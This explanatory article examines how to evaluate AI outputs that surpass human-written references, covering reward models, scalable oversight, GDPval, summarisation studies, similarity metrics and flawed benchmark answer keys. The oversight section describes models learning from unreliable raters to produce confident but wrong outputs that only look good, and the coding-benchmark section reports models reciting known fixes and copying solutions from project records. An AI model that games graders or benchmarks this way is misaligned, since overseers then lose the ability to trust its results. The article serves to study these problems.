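# How to Evaluate AI Outputs That Are Better Than Human-Written References

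## What does it mean for an output to be better than the human reference?

People use language models to summarise documents, translate, answer questions and write code. Most of these tasks have no single right answer, so researchers have long evaluated a model by measuring how close its output comes to a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same task. This method assumes that the reference is better than the model's output, or at least good enough that coming closer to it is an improvement. That assumption fails on many tasks because expert graders now prefer the model's text.

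Calling an output "better than the reference" means only that someone compared the two texts and judged the output better. They may or may not have been able to write either text themselves, or to notice if one of them were wrong.

### Three uses of one human text

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took 123,169 such posts and used the users' summaries in three ways.

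"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used summaries written by Reddit users in three ways. First, it trained a model to reproduce them, which makes the human text a demonstration. Second, it computed ROUGE, an automatic score that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of the human summary. Here the human text is a reference in the strict sense, and an exact copy of it gets the highest possible score. Third, it showed people a post with the model's summary and the Reddit user's, and asked which was better. In this comparison the human text is only a baseline with no special authority. The model's win rate is the share of these blind comparisons in which raters prefer its summary, and it can exceed one half.

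The harm a weak human-written text does depends on how it is used. If it is a demonstration, the model learns its faults. If it is a reference, a better summary loses marks for differing from it. It does the least harm as a baseline, because a better output still wins the comparison, though beating a weak baseline proves little.

Even a direct comparison needs a criterion. Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries by how faithfully they conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. Using this criterion, the researchers still agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. A win rate therefore describes a tendency across many pairs, and any single judgment may have been close.

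### How training on preferences gets past the demonstrations

Developers begin with a model trained to predict text in a very large collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with demonstrated answers, making those answers more probable, word by word. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

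A reward model is a second model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. It learns from comparisons: a rater looks at two answers to the prompt x and says which is better. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on the rule

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores predict an even split between raters, a lead of one point predicts that 73% will prefer A, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts r until the predictions fit the choices that raters made. Since only differences count, the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues put the zero at the average score of the human references, so on their scale any positive score means "better than a typical reference", as far as the reward model can predict raters' choices.

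Reinforcement learning from human feedback joins the pieces. The fine-tuned model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the first model towards answers that score well. The quantity it maximises usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, π₀ is the same probability under the fine-tuned model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

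Training a model to imitate demonstrations limits how good its outputs can get in a way that preference training does not. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the careless ones, and as Stiennon and colleagues point out, its objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its own model, concludes that a model trained this way is limited by the writing ability of the most skilled annotators. In preference training, the model generates many answers without a target text to match. Some happen to be better than any demonstrator would have written, and raters only have to recognise these, not write them, for the next round of training to make such answers more common. In the Reddit experiment, a model trained on preferences won 61% of its comparisons with the human summaries,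 while a model ten times its size, trained only on demonstrations, won 43%.

The argument depends on the idea that judging is easier than writing. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well, and says it applies to both people and models. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. On the Reddit task, training a reward model on the raters' comparisons and then using it to train the writing model gave better summaries than fitting the writing model to the comparisons directly. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries. The difference is puzzling because a reward model learns everything it knows from the comparisons, so it cannot hold more information than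 they do.

They then tried to make judging as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the detour raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the score to be learned was overlap with the human reference. The second result makes sense because grading by overlap requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out.

Both arms of that experiment used preferences, so it explains why learning a judge is useful but is only indirect evidence of how models come to outperform the people who wrote their demonstrations. The 2020 comparison is more direct, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equally large set of high-quality demonstrations. Their data therefore can't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much came from more, and more careful, human work.

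In practice, human demonstrations now carry much less authority than they once did. Lambert reports that strong models now write better demonstrations for ordinary instructions than most human writers could at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

### Three thresholds, and a contract

Suppose a company wants summaries of its supply contracts for managers who will never open the contracts. For one sixty-page contract, the existing reference is a summary that a trainee wrote in twenty minutes. It gives the parties, the price and the five-year term. The rater is one of the company's lawyers.

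**The output is better than the reference.** The model's summary covers everything in the trainee's and adds that the contract renews automatically for five more years unless the company gives notice ninety days before it ends. The lawyer immediately prefers the model's summary. ROUGE gives no credit for the sentence about renewal, because it matches nothing in the trainee's text, and versions of ROUGE that penalise extra words lower the summary's score. Scoring by similarity to the reference therefore fails at this threshold. The natural fix is a better reference, which the company might ask the lawyer to write.

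**The output is better than anything the rater could write.** Now the summary points out that a definition in clause 2 and an exception in a schedule at the back together remove the limit on what the company owes for late delivery. The lawyer would not have found this in the time she has, but given the two clause numbers, she can confirm it in ten minutes. Every method that needs her to produce the right answer now fails. Her own reference would lack the point, as would the output of a model that imitated her, and if she marked summaries against what she would have said, she would mark this one down. She can still compare two summaries and say which is better. *Llama 2* compares this situation to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being able to make it. The analogy understates the difficulty, because a lawyer judging a summary can also get a fact deep in the contract wrong.

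**The output is beyond what the rater can reliably judge.** The lawyer has two summaries. One says the company's liability for late delivery is unlimited, and the other says it is capped. Which is right depends on how the courts of a foreign jurisdiction read a certain phrase, and she does not know that law. Both summaries read well and cite clauses. She has to choose, so she picks the clearer or more confident one. Comparison fails here, and so does the win rate based on it. The failure is also hard to notice. At the first threshold, the lawyer's preference contradicted the ROUGE score, so anyone who looked at both could see there was a problem. Here, the comparisons still produce a win rate, and nothing in the data contradicts it.

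An output can pass these thresholds in any order. A hasty TL;DR is easy to beat, so a model may pass the reference while still writing worse than the rater would. A poor output can also pass the third threshold without passing the other two, as when a summary is full of legal mistakes that the reader cannot spot. The third threshold depends on the output, the rater and the resources the rater has. A specialist in the foreign law would be able to judge the liability clause, and the lawyer might be able to as well, given two free days and a law library. A single summary can also be past the third threshold in some parts and not in others, since the same lawyer judges the renewal clause well and the liability clause badly.

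Ordinary raters already have trouble judging some everyday material. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI system with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) require that the supervision these methods provide, whether labels, reward signals or critiques, stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The term also has an older, looser sense, which concerns work that is too plentiful to check rather than too difficult. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate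 Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) trace this sense to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on making good use of limited human attention in training. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty defeats experts. Difficulty is the relevant problem once a model has passed its references, and Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "amplified oversight" to distinguish it from the problem of volume.

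This is a problem of alignment as well as measurement. Alignment means getting a system to apply its abilities to the goals people choose for it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still performs badly when someone simply asks it to do the task. By this definition, a model is misaligned if it could state the liability clause correctly but gets it wrong because reassuring summaries won more comparisons.

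The formula for R shows why the judge's blind spots end up in the model. If training finds the exact maximum, then for any two summaries a and b of the same contract

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)] × e^((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β).

Suppose summary a contains the legal mistake and summary b is sound. If raters cannot tell them apart, and the reward model has learned from those raters, the two scores are equal and the last factor is 1, so training leaves the odds of a relative to b unchanged. If a reads a little better, the factor rises above 1. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies those odds by about 7.4. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good.

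A developer who tests the finished model with raters of the same ability as those used in training will get a high win rate and no sign of the mistake, because the test raters will miss it too. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues described their summarisers' errors as low in risk and easy to spot, since anyone in doubt could read the original post. They expected later systems to make subtler mistakes that mattered more.

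The problem is still unsolved, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations, and that their staff may struggle to verify this oversight. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using the scalable oversight protocols from the research literature in production.

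## Have models passed the human references, and how is that known?

Scalable oversight is urgent only to the extent that models have overtaken the people whose texts serve as references. Experts now clearly prefer the best models' work to human work for professional documents with complete instructions. But human writers did better in a large comparison of summaries of long or specialised sources. Both results date from the first half of 2026 and include some of the same models.

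### The dispute over summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues' model beat human summaries that Reddit users had written at the end of their own posts. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), Pu, Gao and Wan tested general-purpose models that had no special training in summarising. Raters preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones, and the paper concluded that conventional research on summarisation had become unnecessary.

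In June 2026, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues replied with *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, in which they argued that models have raised the minimum quality of summaries without reaching the best human work. They also cite a 2024 study of news summaries by Zhang and colleagues, in which models only matched new references written by professional freelancers. Weak references may therefore explain part of the models' earlier wins.

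For their own comparison, Liu and colleagues used five collections of documents:

- Chinese web novels, with synopses by editors
- scientific papers, with news articles that explain them to general readers
- groups of news reports about the same event
- recorded talks about scientific papers, with the papers' abstracts
- EU legislation, with official summaries in 24 languages

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 summarised the same material. For each of 1,820 items, three crowd workers saw the source with the five model summaries and the human one, unlabelled and in random order. They were not told that one summary was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (how much of the important content it covers), faithfulness (whether it is true to the source), coherence and conciseness, and then ranked the six overall.

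The human summaries ranked above each model's in most comparisons, from 66% against the strongest model to 90% against the weakest. Their lead came from content, with average scores 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, they scored 0.13 to 0.25 points below GPT-5.4 and Claude.

One could object that the models had poor instructions. Liu and colleagues varied the prompt on a smaller set of 120 items and measured how often the human summary won, averaged over the five models.

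| What the model had to do | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a one-sentence request | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Follow detailed instructions | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| List the key claims first, then write | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Write a draft, then correct it | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Better prompting cut the human win rate on faithfulness by up to ten points, but humans stayed ahead on content throughout.

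Another worry is that the models' training data might have included the published references. That should help the models, if anything, and a further test supports this. Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, without AI tools and with up to two hours for each. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections, though only by 0.03 to 0.09 points, and each collection had only 24 new summaries. The lead itself matters more than its growth, because the writers were crowd workers with enough time, not editors or lawyers.

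Some earlier studies found that models' summaries were also more factually consistent than human ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how those studies checked facts. The usual method compares each claim with the source document and counts anything absent from the source as an error. It therefore marks down a science journalist who adds true background, but not a model that stays close to the paper. On the science-news collection, this method gave the human texts a score of 0.689 and the models an average of 0.741. When the checking software could also search the web, the human texts scored higher than the models. But on the other four collections, the human texts led by about 0.06 even without web search, so background knowledge cannot fully explain the older findings. GPT-5.4 did all the checking, so these scores depend on a model's judgment.

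Liu and colleagues offer a second explanation for the older results: those studies often asked raters for a single overall preference, and fluent prose can hide thin content. This doesn't fit their own data very well, since their raters also gave an overall ranking and strongly favoured the humans. Perhaps scoring informativeness and faithfulness made the raters pay more attention to content. Testing that would require a second group of raters who only ranked.

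The human victory also has caveats. Of the 787 people who took the entry test for raters, the researchers accepted only the 167 whose scores tracked an expert's, and they later excluded anyone who diverged too far from the other raters. This selection partly explains the high agreement that the study reports. The sources were often long and technical, and a crowd worker comparing six summaries of a whole story arc from a novel may not have checked every claim. The models also had to write within 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and in the main comparison they had no chance to revise.

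### GDPval

The best evidence in the models' favour comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks that OpenAI released in September 2025. *GDPval* starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then selects the occupations in each sector that have the highest total wages and involve mainly computer work. This gives 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges.

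People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and a deliverable. The deliverable is the document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other file that the expert produced in response, and it serves as the human reference. In an example from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster on *GDPval* (2026), a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into an illustrated guide to booking rooms. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Reviewers from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete each task with the information given, so these references were prepared far more carefully than a Reddit user's TL;DR.

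OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for its main comparison. Each model attempted every task three times. For each attempt, three experts from the relevant occupation compared the model's deliverable with the human one, both unlabeled, and explained their choice. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons, nine per task.

The best model in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Experts preferred the human deliverable in the other 52.4%, so no model had passed the references. Axios (2025) nevertheless ran the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*.

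Models passed the human references over the following months. The 2026 poster reports several models above 50% and the best at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more expensive Pro version of GPT-5.5 scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary version, so gaps of two or three points between models probably mean little.

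These figures count ties in the model's favour. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, lists wins alone as a separate, stricter measure. For GPT-5.5 the distinction hardly affects the conclusion. The human deliverable won 15.1% of comparisons, so the model won more often than it lost unless more than 69.8% were ties.

Later announcements from OpenAI give no comparable number. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reported results on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval listed among the evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The results are Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player beats another from the gap between their ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 1,748 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494, so on the usual Elo scale Sol should win 81% of comparisons between the two. The ratings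 do not show how often either model would beat a human expert. The evaluation tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the next generation, contain no GDPval result.

Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated something like this, noting that stronger models could eventually replace the human baseline so that the measure would never reach a ceiling. But the scale then no longer has a human reference point.

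### From "preferred" to "better"

Several features of GDPval affect how much we can infer from the expert choices behind the 84.9% share of wins and ties.

**Experts often disagreed.** Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as

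A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over pairs of graders, where H₁ and H₂ are the two scores. Graders who tossed coins and never declared a tie would reach 50%, so 71% is some way from chance and further from unanimity. Random disagreement can't explain the April result, because it pulls a win rate towards one half. But agreement was lower for the more capable models, whose work is harder to tell apart from an expert's, so the verdicts become less dependable just as the comparison gets close.

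OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. The grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own writing. It had no internet access and could run only Python code, and OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

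**The comparison was not fully blind.** The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model's work might have rated it lower out of distrust or higher out of admiration. The direction of any bias is unknown and could differ between occupations.

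Presentation helped models win votes. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 results with better layout than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a longer prompt, largely about inspecting the finished pages, the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points with no change in its professional knowledge.

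Results by file type support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 45% to 48% of comparisons when the deliverable was a PDF, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, but only 14% when it was plain text. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Plain text has no layout for graders to prefer, which could explain Claude's lower win rate there. But the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the file type may not be the cause.

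Experts have good reason to care about presentation, since a client would send back a slide deck with text running off the page. They also judged more than presentation, as Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often for failing to follow instructions. But a single vote combines how a document looks with whether it is right, so a model can raise its score by improving either.

**A win does not rule out a serious mistake.** Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better, which is roughly what the disagreement between graders would predict. Close to half of the ratings called the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% called it unfit for use or worse, including some 3% that called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken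 diagnosis. In the win rate, a catastrophic failure and an acceptable but weaker report each count as one loss. The review covered only the losses, so if a grader had missed a dangerous error in a well-presented document and voted for it, the review would not have caught the error.

**Graders judged 89% of the published tasks to be well specified.** In an office, though, working out what the client needs and where the figures are can be a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require talking to other people, a lot of unwritten know-how or a company's own software. In the 2025 results,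 models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

**Each human reference was one piece of work by one expert.** Beating it does not show that a model can beat the best work in the profession, or what a team with a reviewer would have delivered. This limit applies to every comparison with a human reference, though OpenAI selected these experts for their experience and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants.

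Some evidence from outside GDPval suggests that its scores track something people value. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a study of business users from December 2026, found that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in the use of the most advanced models. But customers may overlook the same errors as the graders.

### One model, two verdicts

On GDPval, GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of the time against professionals' work. But in the summarisation study, raters ranked the human summary above GPT-5.4's in at least 66% of comparisons.

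Working conditions may be part of the explanation. In the original GDPval tests, OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, and could build a file, inspect it and fix it. The summarisers mostly wrote one short text in a single attempt. The raters also differed. GDPval's graders were professionals choosing between finished products, while Liu and colleagues' crowd workers scored how completely and accurately a text conveyed a particular source. GDPval may also give so much weight to presentation that a model can lead despite weaker content. The low scores on plain text in 2025 are consistent with this, but they come from much older models. Asking GDPval's experts to score accuracy and layout separately, as the summarisation raters did with content and style, would help settle this question.

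Until someone does that, how secure the claim is depends on the task. It is secure for casual references such as Reddit summaries. For self-contained professional documents with full instructions, it is secure as a claim about which documents experts prefer, but less certain as a claim about which are more accurate. For summaries, the dispute is mostly about long sources. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers in their study into thirds by length and had the five models judge the summaries, with none scoring its own. The human summaries led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third and by 0.54 for the longest, where the models also lost their advantage in coherence.

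## What happens to the scores when the reference is the weaker text?

A developer can score a model's output against a human reference by measuring how similar the two texts are, using the reference as an answer key, or asking a rater which text is better. Each method still produces a score once the model's outputs are better than the reference, but the score no longer means the same thing.

### Scores that measure similarity

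ROUGE and BLEU count runs of consecutive words that two texts share. For ROUGE-1, which counts single words, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, and precision P is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference. The score is usually F1 = 2PR/(P + R). ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU, the traditional metric for translation, combines the precision for runs of one to four words and lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference:

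BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the precision for runs of n words, and r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output.

Suppose the trainee's summary of the supply contract reads "The contract runs for five years". One model writes the same sentence and correctly adds "and renews automatically unless cancelled". Another writes "The contract runs for nine years", which is false. The first output contains all six of the reference's words but also five others, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.71. The false one matches five words out of six and scores 0.83. ROUGE-L gives the same two scores. On ROUGE-2, the better sentence scores 0.67 and the false one 0.60, so which output ranks higher depends on the ROUGE variant.

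Learned metrics penalise differences in wording less. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. A paraphrase lowers the score only slightly, but the words about renewal still have no close counterpart in the reference, so they lower the precision. BLEURT is a language model trained further on people's ratings, so it can learn which differences matter. It takes in the reference and the output but not the contract, so it can't check whether an addition is true. COMET, a metric for translation, also takes in the source text, which makes it possible to recognise a correct departure from the reference.

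People also summarise the same document differently. *References Matter* (2025) measured how much this affects system rankings, using collections with several human summaries per document. The researchers randomly chose one human summary per document as the reference, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

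| Metric | Average τ, news articles (20 systems) | Average τ, 12 genres (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word stems) | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If two rankings have a Kendall correlation of τ, they disagree on the order of (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs of systems. On the news articles, this share is 31% for BLEU and 7% for BLEURT. The figures for the 12 genres are less precise because four systems make only six pairs. In a third collection, with summaries of at most 75 characters, every metric had an average τ above 0.7.

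Unstable rankings do not show that the references were worse than the outputs, but three master's students also rated the summaries for the 12 genres and typically scored the models' higher. They named Claude 3.5's summary the best of nine in 17% of cases, compared with an average of 9% for each human summary. The metrics' scores on this collection had little or no correlation with the students' ratings, and adding references did not help. Extra references did bring the metrics closer to expert ratings on the news articles, where the test used older and weaker systems.

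*Evaluating Automatic Metrics* (2024) found a similar pattern in translation. As the systems improved, the correlation between metrics and human judgment most often fell, though in some language pairs it stayed flat or rose. Part of such a fall occurs because when all the outputs are good, the differences between them are small compared with the noise in the ratings. This lowers the correlation even if the metric works as well as before.

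A 2023 translation contest separated the two effects better. In *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023), professional translators marked the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, with 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. The human reference averaged 4.83 points per segment (roughly a sentence). Eleven of the 15 systems did better, and the best averaged 2.10. The organisers rechecked the reference and confirmed that it contained many errors.

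They then built a new reference by taking the translation with the fewest error points for each segment, which lowered the average to 0.66. Every metric that used a reference now agreed better with the translators. The outputs had not changed, so small differences between good outputs cannot explain the improvement. From English to German, where the human reference had beaten every system, the same procedure cut the reference's error score from 2.96 to 0.87 but hardly affected agreement on individual segments. Improving a reference therefore seems to help most when the systems already outperform it. The gain for Chinese is probably inflated, because the same ratings were used to select the new reference and to evaluate the metrics.

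Freitag and colleagues leave open whether a reference must always be better than the system it scores, but their results suggest that it need not be. With the poor Chinese reference, the correlation between a system's average score and the translators' judgments was still 0.90 for COMET and 0.73 for BLEU, although some systems were so bad that they were easy to rank. Training may explain part of COMET's advantage. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) found in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* that another metric became more robust to machine-translated references after training on human ratings.

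### Wrong answer keys

When questions have a single right answer, the reference is an answer key, and people make mistakes in writing those too. Let a be the model's true accuracy, e the share of questions with a wrong key, and m the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. If the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, the model gets a point in two situations. Either it is right and so is the key, with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong in the same way, with probability (1 − a)·e·m. Therefore

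measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e·m.

The table uses e = 0.08 and m = 0.25, the value of m for random choices among four wrong options.

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.830 |
| Very good | 0.98 | 0.902 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.920 |
| Reproduces the key, errors included | 0.92 | 1.000 |

The very good model makes a fifth as many mistakes as the good one, but its measured error rate is more than half the good model's (9.8% against 17%). The model that reproduces the key violates the independence assumption. It was probably trained on the answers, and it outscores a model that gets everything right.

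Several audits show how common flawed questions are. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions are faulty. This figure is higher than e in the formula because it also counts unclear questions and questions with no correct option or more than one. Of the 100 virology questions they checked, 57 had a fault, and about a third had a wrong key. In one, the answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

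When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. But only 43 questions remained, and the first and last of the ten models in the comparison were just three questions apart. In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They may have memorised the key, but a model that hadn't could also match it on a question with two right options.

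Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. Among 300 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the key for one. In one of the removed problems, a farmer has ten stalls but divides his new cows among "the twenty stalls".

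On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark. On GSM8K and three others, the faulty questions outnumbered leading models' errors, so the models must have matched the answer key on some faulty questions. But cleaning the data also exposed real failures that the noise had hidden. When asked about someone stirring coffee with a pen, most models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, wrongly answered that the pen, not the coffee, ended up full of ink. The audit's counts are minimums because nobody inspected a question if every model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

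Answer keys for harder questions are more difficult to check because fewer people know the answers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically verified and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Wrong keys distort results little while models fail most questions, but they can account for most of the remaining "errors" when a model scores near the top of the scale.

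In coding benchmarks, the reference is often a programmer's original fix for a bug, and a model's version must pass hidden tests written for that fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so any correct fix that used another name failed.

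The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published result was already 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and attributed it to a later release of the software. In a further test, every leading model could recite the human fix, or details of the task text, for some tasks. Part of the score therefore came from knowing the key, as in the last row of the table.

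OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Some tests were so weak that incomplete fixes passed, which raised scores. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, but the best had reached 80.3%. Copying may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

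### Win rates with fallible raters

A win rate does not penalise an output for differing from the reference, but it does depend on raters who make mistakes. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the model's output really is better, and q the probability that a rater picks the better text. A rater votes for the output by being right when it is better or wrong when it is worse, so

observed win rate = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q).

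With q = 0.75, true win rates of 60%, 80% and 100% appear as 55%, 65% and 75%, so a model whose every output beats the reference still loses a quarter of its comparisons. If q is above one half, the observed rate falls on the correct side of 50%, but it can never exceed q.

Researchers seldom know q, the probability that a rater judges correctly. If two raters err independently and equally often, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts would put q at about 0.82. But agreement does not reveal mistakes that raters share.

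Shared preferences can also raise a win rate. Suppose the outputs are better in half of the comparisons, and raters recognise a better output 90% of the time but a better reference only 60% of the time because they like the model's style. The observed win rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%, although neither side is better overall.

The ceiling depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose raters declare a tie in 20% of comparisons, the output is better in all the others, and q is 0.75. Counting ties as wins gives a win rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, which is above q. Counting each tie as half a win gives 70%, and leaving ties out gives 75%. That last figure would probably be higher in practice, because raters tend to declare ties in the cases they would otherwise have got wrong.

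The size of the quality gap matters too, since raters make fewer mistakes when one text is clearly better. In the formula used to train reward models, a lead of one point corresponds to a q of 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. If a model used to beat the reference by one point every time and now beats it by three, its true win rate is still 100%, but its observed win rate has risen from 73% to 95%. Someone who sees only the observed rate might mistake the larger margin for more frequent wins.

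### Repairing or replacing the reference

The most direct remedy is a better reference. This works well for answer keys, because on a clean set of questions every remaining error is the model's. But making a better reference takes a lot of expert work. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each task in its first audit, and Freitag and colleagues needed professional ratings of all the competing translations to assemble their better reference. A new generation of models may surpass the improved reference too.

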